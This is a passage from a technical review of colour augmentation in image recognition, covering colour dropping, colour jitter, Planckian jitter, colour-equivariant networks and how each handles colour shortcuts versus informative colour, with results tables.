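### Colour dropping on birds and cars

An older experiment compared birds, for which colour is often informative, with cars, for which it usually is not. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, pretrained networks to work out how patches of a photograph fit together. This task also has a colour shortcut. Camera lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint coloured fringes that point away from the centre of the image. A network can use these fringes to locate a patch without recognising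 anything in it.

A common remedy was colour dropping, which withholds one or more colour channels during pretraining. Mundhenk and colleagues compared it with no colour processing, under both a basic training recipe and a fuller one. They fine-tuned the pretrained networks to recognise 200 bird species or many car models, and averaged three runs for each result.

| Pretraining | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
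| Basic recipe | 65.0% | 80.2% |
| Basic recipe, colour dropping | 62.4% | 79.7% |
| Fuller recipe | 68.2% | 83.7% |
| Fuller recipe, colour dropping | 65.7% | 82.9% |

Colour dropping lowered performance by 2.5 to 2.7 points on birds and 0.5 to 0.8 on cars. The loss on birds remained after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, so training on labelled birds did not fully restore what pretraining had left out. Mundhenk and colleagues were puzzled that colour dropping did not help with cars.

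They also tried blurring only the colour information and leaving the light and dark detail sharp, which hides the fringes but preserves the broad pattern of a bird's plumage. This scored 65.2% on birds with the basic recipe and 68.4% with the fuller one, both slightly better than with no colour processing. A developer who knows exactly where a colour shortcut comes from can sometimes remove it without losing the useful colour.

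For the cars, Mundhenk and colleagues also swapped colour channels to create extra images for fine-tuning. They reasoned that any model of car comes in several colours, but that these are often muted for family saloons and vivid for sports cars. Swapping channels suits this pattern well because it changes hue but preserves saturation. They say it seemed to improve accuracy in earlier, unpublished experiments.

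### Losses that the average hides

With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, large losses in a few classes can have little effect on average accuracy. If accuracy on two classes fell from 100% to 50%, the average would drop by only 0.1 percentage points.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) looked for such losses by training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without colour jitter. They applied jitter to half of the images, with all four settings at 0.1. It raised average accuracy by 0.1 points. Most classes gained, but a significant number lost accuracy. Stronger or more frequent jitter lowered the average.

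It is unclear how many of those losses came from missing colour information. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two points. Suppose two networks are equally accurate on a class, but on 10% of its images one is right and the other wrong. The measured difference between them would then typically be about

√(0.10 / 50) ≈ 4.5 points

Some classes would therefore appear to lose accuracy even if jitter had no effect. The evidence would be stronger if the losses, averaged over several networks, were concentrated in classes that differ mainly in colour.

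The better-known figures for class-level harm come from random cropping and shouldn't be applied to colour jitter. Earlier studies found that strong cropping lowered accuracy by up to 20% on some ImageNet classes. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that much of this drop came from ambiguous labels. For the 50 classes that lost most, accuracy fell by an average of 5% with the original labels but 1% with corrected labels that allow several right answers per image.

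Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation for the remaining losses could apply to colour too. A close crop of a car can look like a picture of a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars and loses accuracy on the wheel class. Similarly, hue jitter could turn limes yellow and lead a network to label some lemons as limes. The team raised accuracy on the affected classes by changing the cropping for the classes they were being mistaken for, but did not test this with colour jitter.

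Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, also report how much accuracy varied between classes under colour jitter. With ordinary training, the standard deviation was 16.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 15.8 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 11.8 and 5.9 under random cropping. But their jitter changed only brightness, contrast and saturation, and they don't report how it compares with unaugmented training. Fashion-MNIST images are grey, so a loss of colour can't explain the wide spread there. Severe changes in brightness or contrast are a more likely cause.

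### Robot arms that stopped using colour

The clearest example of this loss is in the robot-control models of Watanabe and colleagues. These models output arm movements instead of labels, so they aren't classifiers, but choosing between a red and a blue ball of the same shape is similar to the two-flower problem.

The augmentation was meant to make the models robust to changes in lighting. Watanabe and colleagues first trained SmolVLA on three sets of simulated tasks, with and without wide random changes in colour that included full hue rotation. They tested each version in normal light, with greyscale images, and under a simulated spotlight tuned to cause failures. The table gives success rates.

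| Task set | Colour augmentation | Normal | Greyscale | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | no | 81.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial | yes | 79.4% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| Object | no | 89.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Object | yes | 89.8% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | no | 58.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | yes | 50.2% | 47.8% | 47.2% |

On the first two task sets, augmentation almost completely protected models from the spotlight, with little or no loss in performance. These tasks rarely require telling apart objects of the same shape by colour, so a model could ignore colour and still succeed. The greyscale results show that the augmented models needed little or no colour information.

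The cost became visible with the real red and blue balls described earlier. Watanabe and colleagues ran 80 trials of each version of SmolVLA in normal light. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Augmentation | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Wide colour changes, including hue | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| The same changes, with hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |

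The model trained with hue changes completed the task with the right ball 39 times and grasped the wrong one 37 times, about as expected from choosing at random. It was better at the movement, with four other failures compared with 15 for the version trained without augmentation. The overall success rate of 48.8% therefore reflects both better handling and an almost complete loss of colour discrimination.

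Leaving hue unchanged prevented the loss and kept the protection against the spotlight. On a task with a single ball, both augmented versions succeeded in 67.5% of trials under the spotlight, while the version without augmentation always failed. With two balls, the fixed-hue version succeeded in 88.8% of trials under the spotlight, compared with 37.5% for the version with hue changes. It was also better at telling red objects from pink ones in normal light (82.5% against 50.0%).

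Fixing the hue made little difference to a second model, π0.5. Without any augmentation, it succeeded 38 times and took the wrong ball 35 times, so it could barely use colour to begin with. With fixed hue, the figures were 41 and 39. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its original pretraining was responsible.

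## Can a model resist colour shortcuts and still use colour?

In the previous section, Watanabe and colleagues kept hue fixed and varied only saturation and brightness, after which their robot arm could handle a coloured spotlight and still tell a red ball from a blue one. They could choose that remedy because they knew the task needed hue. Other methods aim to resist colour shifts and still use colour without giving up hue changes altogether. They use more realistic jitter, build colour into the network's design, or let the training data determine how much colour to ignore. All of them need a way to distinguish a shortcut from informative colour, and the training data can't always provide one.

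### Two tasks with the same training set

Suppose a training set contains only green digits from 0 to 4, all labelled 0, and red digits from 5 to 9, all labelled 1. Two different tasks could have produced it. If the label depends on the digit, and later images will come in either colour, then colour is a shortcut. If the label depends on the colour, and later images will pair colours with digits at random, then colour is the right cue.

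A training method receives the same images and labels either way, so it produces the same classifier. For a red 3, the right answer is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. If the classifier gets a share c of such conflicting images right in the first task, it gets 1 − c of them right in the second, and its average over the two tasks is

(c + (1 − c)) / 2 = 1/2

Neither more data of the same kind nor a better network changes this. A method that resists the shortcut here must contain an assumption that favours shape, and that assumption will be wrong whenever colour is the real cue.

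If colour matches the label in only 90% of the training images, the other 10% provide some evidence about which cue is more reliable. In the version of Coloured MNIST without flipped labels, the digit predicts the label correctly in all of those images, so the data favour the digit. In the original version, the flipped labels make colour the better predictor (85% against 75%), so the combined training data favour the wrong cue.

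### Jitter that imitates lighting

Planckian jitter, the method of Zini and colleagues, assumes that the light in a scene varies but the objects keep their own colours. It relights each training image as if the light came from a black body, an idealised object whose glow depends only on its temperature. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a temperature T between 3,000 K, which gives an orange light, and 15,000 K, which gives a bluish one. Compute the light's strength at each wavelength λ from 400 to 700 nanometres, in steps of 10, using Planck's law: σ(λ) = 2πhc² / (λ⁵ (exp(hc / kTλ) − 1)). Here h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant.
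2. Convert this spectrum to a red, green and blue triple (r, g, b), holding its lightness fixed so that only the tint varies.
3. Multiply each channel of the image by its part of the triple: R′ = rR, G′ = gG, B′ = bB. This assumes that the original light was white.
4. Adjust brightness and contrast with I″ = c_B c_C I′ + (1 − c_C) μ(c_B I′), where I′ is the relit image, μ is the average over the image, and both coefficients are 0.8.

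Suppose a warm light multiplies red, green and blue by 1.2, 1 and 0.7. A grey pixel, (100, 100, 100), becomes (120, 100, 70), which is tan. The orange pixel from earlier, (200, 100, 50), becomes (240, 100, 35), and its hue moves only from 20° to 19°. By contrast, the hue step of colour jitter leaves greys unchanged and moves strong colours a long way.

Planckian jitter therefore can't remove the shortcut in Coloured MNIST. Pure red and pure green each have only one non-zero channel, so multiplying the channels to simulate a different light doesn't change their hue. The method can only weaken shortcuts that resemble a change in lighting, such as a camera's colour cast.

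Zini and colleagues mainly wanted to preserve informative colour in pretraining. They also tried combining the features of two networks, one pretrained with default jitter and the other with Planckian jitter. Each network produces 512 features per image, and a linear classifier receives all 1,024. The table shows accuracy at 32 pixels.

| Jitter in pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
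| Default | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Planckian | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Default, joined with default without greyscale | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| Default, joined with Planckian | 63.5% | 51.7% |

The realistic light colours can't have contributed much to Planckian jitter's flower score, because brightness and contrast jitter alone reached 42.0%. They mattered more on CIFAR-100, where brightness and contrast jitter alone scored 31.8%. Combining the two sets of features gave the best result on both datasets, and did so again with three other pretraining methods.

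At 224 pixels, the results for single networks were mixed:

| Dataset | Default | Planckian | Default and Planckian | Two default networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 54.5% | 56.3% | 60.7% | 56.2% |
| Vegetables and fruit | 67.6% | 65.8% | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| Textures | 71.4% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| Social events | 59.9% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Flowers | 93.2% | 90.3% | 94.0% | 93.1% |

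Default jitter won on flowers and on vegetables and fruit, two of the datasets where colour would be most expected to help. The joined features were best on all five datasets. Some of that gain comes from using two networks, since two networks with default jitter beat a single one by up to three points. The mixed pair still beat the default pair by 0.9 to 7.0 points, so the two kinds of jitter seem to preserve different information.

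The drawback is having to train and run two networks whose features partly overlap. Zini and colleagues suggest that a single network could reserve part of its features for each kind of jitter, but they leave this for later work.

Joined features don't protect against a colour shortcut in the labelled data. The final classifier receives some features with plenty of colour information and some with little, and if colour predicts the labels, it will use the colour-rich ones. However, the method lets developers decide later whether to use those features. If they know that colour is misleading for one task, they can leave out the Planckian features there and keep them for another.

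### Sharing filters across hues

An ordinary network may have to learn one filter for the edge of a red petal and another for the same edge in blue. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network that learns the filter once and applies it in several hues.

Each filter in the first layer has a red, a green and a blue weight at every position. The network makes n copies of the filter by rotating these three weights around the grey line, on which all three are equal. With θ = 360° × k/n for copy k, the rotation is

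- R′ = (C + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B
- G′ = (a + b)R + (C + a)G + (a − b)B
- B′ = (a − b)R + (a + b)G + (C + a)B

where C = cos θ, a = (1 − C)/3 and b = sin θ / √3. For three copies, the first turn is 120°, so C = −1/2 and a = b = 1/2. Then C + a and a − b are both 0 and a + b is 1, which leaves R′ = B, G′ = R and B′ = G. This is the channel order BRG, and the second turn gives GBR. Three hue rotations are therefore the original channel order and the two cyclic ones, without the swaps.

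If a filter responds only to red, its hue-rotated copies respond only to green and only to blue, so the layer produces three maps. A red digit appears in the first map, and the same digit in green appears in the second. This property is called colour equivariance and is written Φ(gx) = g′Φ(x), where Φ is the layer, g rotates the image's hues and g′ cyclically shifts the maps by one place. Colour invariance is the special case in which g′ changes nothing. Later layers cyclically shift their own weights in the same way, so the order of the maps still records the colour.

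The classifier can use that record if the last step keeps the maps separate. If the network instead pools them, for instance by taking the largest of the three values, its output is the same for all three rotations.

Lengyel and colleagues showed the benefit of keeping separate maps by testing networks on digits in three colours, where the label was both the digit and its colour. The 1,514 training images were spread very unevenly across the 30 classes. The equivariant network scored 91.4% and an ordinary one 71.6%, with the largest gains on the rare classes. If a training set has many red 4s and few blue ones, sharing filters lets the network use the shape it learned from the red 4s to recognise the blue ones. Colour jitter can't do this, because it destroys the colour information needed to predict the label. With jitter, neither network did better than the pooled version, which scored 29.4%.

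For photographs, they pooled the maps at the end. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, then average accuracy over hue shifts from −180° to 180°. The equivariant networks use three rotations throughout.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, jitter | Equivariant | Equivariant, jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 66.8 / 13.4 | 68.8 / 68.4 | 68.2 / 33.3 | 74.2 / 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 / 47.0 | 69.2 / 69.1 | 71.4 / 59.0 | 71.1 / 71.1 |
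| Cats and dogs | 69.9 / 37.6 | 72.7 / 72.3 | 70.2 / 54.0 | 73.3 / 72.9 |
| Cars | 76.5 / 55.6 | 80.6 / 80.7 | 76.2 / 67.2 | 79.8 / 79.8 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 / 54.7 | 69.4 / 67.1 | 66.9 / 56.9 | 65.6 / 64.5 |

Ordinary colour jitter gave far more protection against hue shifts than the equivariant design did on its own. Adding the equivariant design to jitter raised accuracy on flowers by more than five points on both tests, but lowered it on cars and ImageNet.

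One reason is that the extra maps use up capacity. To keep the number of weights equal, Lengyel and colleagues narrowed their 18-layer network from 64 channels to 55, and it still needed nearly three times as much arithmetic. Sharing filters in only the first two of the network's four stages worked better on ImageNet. With jitter, that version scored 69.4% on the original images and 68.7% on the shifted ones.

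Without jitter, the equivariant network did best on flowers at hue shifts of −120°, 0° and 120°, and worse in between. Hue jitter covers the shifts in between, and it only has to reach 60° in each direction to do so, which is a hue setting of about 0.17. This is consistent with Lengyel and colleagues' finding that settings above 0.2 made no clear difference to the equivariant network.

Without the final pooling, the network became as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one. The protection therefore comes from invariance, which jitter also encourages, and it has a similar drawback. A pooled network can't distinguish two pictures that differ only by a 120° rotation of every hue. It can still use smaller differences, such as that between red and yellow, and differences in hue between parts of a picture.

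On Coloured MNIST, pooling should remove the shortcut, since pure red and pure green are exactly 120° apart in hue. Without pooling, nothing in the design discourages the network from using the shortcut. In another experiment, each digit had its own typical hue, and the equivariant network beat the ordinary one however strongly digit and hue were linked. But the link was the same in the training and test images, so relying on colour helped. The experiment shows that the network uses colour efficiently, which would be a disadvantage if the link did not hold in the test images.

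### Adding saturation

Rotating colours around the grey line can produce invalid values at angles other than 120° and 240°. For example, rotating pure red by 60° gives (170, 170, −85), and clipping the negative value makes the rotation irreversible. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) avoids this by shifting the hue of the image instead of rotating the filters. With four hues, this made the first layer's departure from exact equivariance more than a thousand times smaller. It improved accuracy only slightly in a test on simulated shapes in unfamiliar colours, reducing the error from 0.6% to zero.

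Their larger change was to extend the equivariance to saturation. The network processes a duller copy of each image, the original and a more vivid copy, then pools the results at the end. Unlike hue, saturation has a maximum, so the vivid copy loses some information to clipping and the equivariance is only approximate.

On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, the saturation-equivariant network scored 83.9% on an unseen hospital, compared with 71.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 71.2% for the earlier hue-equivariant design. Adding four hues to the saturation copies lowered the score to 80.9%. Scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points for the ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues did not include colour jitter in this comparison, and other studies of these slides, with different set-ups, found larger gains from jitter.

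The same network did badly on ordinary photographs, scoring 60.7% on CIFAR-100 compared with 68.0% for a standard network. The four-hue version gained about four points on cats and dogs and five on cars, but lost nearly three on CIFAR-100. A developer therefore has to know which property of colour varies without affecting the label. Yang and colleagues relied on such knowledge for the slides, setting the size of the saturation steps after looking at the range of saturation in the training and validation images.

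### Dropping an invariance only when the data contradict it

The selective network of Mouli and Ribeiro, which could ignore colour in one digit task and use it in another, starts from a list of possible invariances and keeps as many as it can. To do this, it splits the weights of each filter. Weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for red, green and blue, for example, are the sum of two parts:

(0.3, 0.3, 0.3) + (0.4, −0.2, −0.2)

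The first part gives the same output for every channel order, and the second part responds to colour. Training then minimises

error on the training images + λR

where R is a penalty and λ its strength. With several candidate transformations, such as rotations, flips and channel orders, the method sorts the weights into parts by which transformations leave them unaffected. It finds the least invariant part in use. R is the number of parts that are more invariant than this one, plus the number in use at the same level. If channel order is the only candidate, R is 1 when every colour part is zero and 2 otherwise. (Training uses a smooth approximation, since a count has no slope to follow.) Mouli and Ribeiro then choose the largest λ whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best.

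This rule makes the method's response to a shortcut fairly predictable. In the training set that fits two tasks, digit and colour both predict every label, so a model can ignore colour without losing accuracy. The penalty therefore pushes it to use the digit, which is right for the first task but wrong for the second.

The rule should fail on Coloured MNIST. Ignoring colour there lowers the best possible validation accuracy by ten points, well over the 5% allowance, so the rule would lead to a weaker penalty and the model would keep the shortcut. Mouli and Ribeiro's tests don't cover this case, because colour was either constant in training or part of the label.

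Their theory also excludes colour shortcuts. It assumes that whatever selects the irrelevant transformation is independent of whatever determines the label, and a colour shortcut is a dependence between the two. They also infer that orientation doesn't matter if every training picture is upright, on the grounds that people who collect data try to vary what matters. This reasoning could justify ignoring colour if every car in a training set were red, but it doesn't help when colour varies with the label, as when the sports cars are red and the vans are white.

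### A different tolerance for each flower

Even within one dataset, colour can matter for some images and not for others. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts*, extended the hue-equivariant design so that the network learns how much hue change to tolerate for each image. Training minimises

classification error + λ Σ KL(q ‖ uniform)

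where q describes which hue rotations the network uses for that image, and the sum runs over the layers that can adjust it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from giving every rotation equal weight. The network therefore pays a cost for departing from full tolerance, and training accepts that cost only if it improves classification enough.

A small added network gives each rotation a weight, and a layer uses the rotations whose weights exceed a threshold. With three rotations and a threshold of 0.25, the layer uses one rotation if the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, two if they are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and all three if they are equal.

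| Network | Flowers, 3 hues | Flowers, 6 hues |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, fixed | 68.0 ± 0.5% | 65.0 ± 0.7% |
| One learned tolerance for all images | 67.2 ± 1.5% | 66.8 ± 0.7% |
| Learned tolerance for each image | 69.4 ± 0.6% | 69.3 ± 0.4% |

An ordinary network scored 64.6%. The gain from adjusting the tolerance to each image is small with three hues and clearer with six.

The network was confident about a Barberton daisy only near its natural colour. Shifting the daisy's hues by about 60° makes it purple, like an osteospermum, or yellow, like a sunflower, depending on the direction. The network recognised one snapdragon at every hue, presumably from its unusual shape. This was not true of every snapdragon, since Kim and colleagues found at least one image in every class for which the network was not invariant to hue.

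These tests used photographs from the same source as the training set. If one camera with a warm cast had taken all the pictures of one species, hue would help to identify that species in training, and a narrower tolerance would lower the classification error, as it does for the daisy. The method cannot distinguish the camera's tint from the colour of the petals. Its penalty for departing from full tolerance favours shape only if shape predicts the species nearly as well as hue does.

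### Different jitter for different classes

A simpler approach is to vary the augmentation by class. To find which class to adjust, Kirichenko and colleagues track the confusion rate, the share of images of class k that the network labels as class l, as the augmentation gets stronger. If the network labels more and more lemons as limes, they adjust the augmentation for limes. Earlier researchers had adjusted it for the classes that lost accuracy, which didn't help. With cropping on ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

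Changing the colours in some classes more than in others could create a new shortcut. Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, contain only naturally red objects, and the program rotates the hues of half the images in A and none in B. Any blue object in the training set then belongs to A, and two thirds of the red ones belong to B. Colour was originally unrelated to the class, but now a network can lower its training error by favouring B for red objects, and it will make mistakes on natural pictures of A. Using the same gentle jitter for lemons and limes avoids creating a shortcut for telling those two classes apart, although it could still create one for distinguishing them from the other classes.

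Confusion rates can also mislead if the colour shortcut holds in the validation images. Removing the shortcut then increases the confusions, so the method weakens the jitter. Someone still has to judge which classes the model should use colour to tell apart.

### What a few differently coloured images can settle

The two-task argument holds only if the training set contains no conflicting images. If a developer can obtain even one red 3 with a reliable label, that label shows which task is intended.

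Noisy labels make this slightly harder. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in Coloured MNIST, and the developer initially considers the two tasks equally likely. Each conflicting image then has a 75% chance of tripling the odds in favour of the true task and a 25% chance of dividing them by three. The odds reach at least 100 to 1 once the images supporting the true task outnumber those against it by five, which takes about ten conflicting images on average.

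Adding ten images to a training set of 50,000 would achieve little because they would barely affect the average training error. They are more useful for choosing between networks already trained with different colour settings, or between the two halves of a joined set of features.

A second dataset can help even if nobody suspects colour, but only if the link between colour and label differs in strength between the datasets, as it does in the two training sets of Coloured MNIST. The comparison also relies on cues that have been stable so far staying stable.

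Without such images, the developer has to rely on knowing how the pictures were produced, for example that lamps vary in colour and petals of a given species mostly don't. This knowledge is hard to apply when a picture contains both informative and misleading colours, such as a bird's plumage and the background behind it. The methods in this section set colour changes for the whole picture or the whole class. A developer with outlines of the birds could instead jitter only the background, which would break the link between its colour and the label and leave the plumage unchanged.
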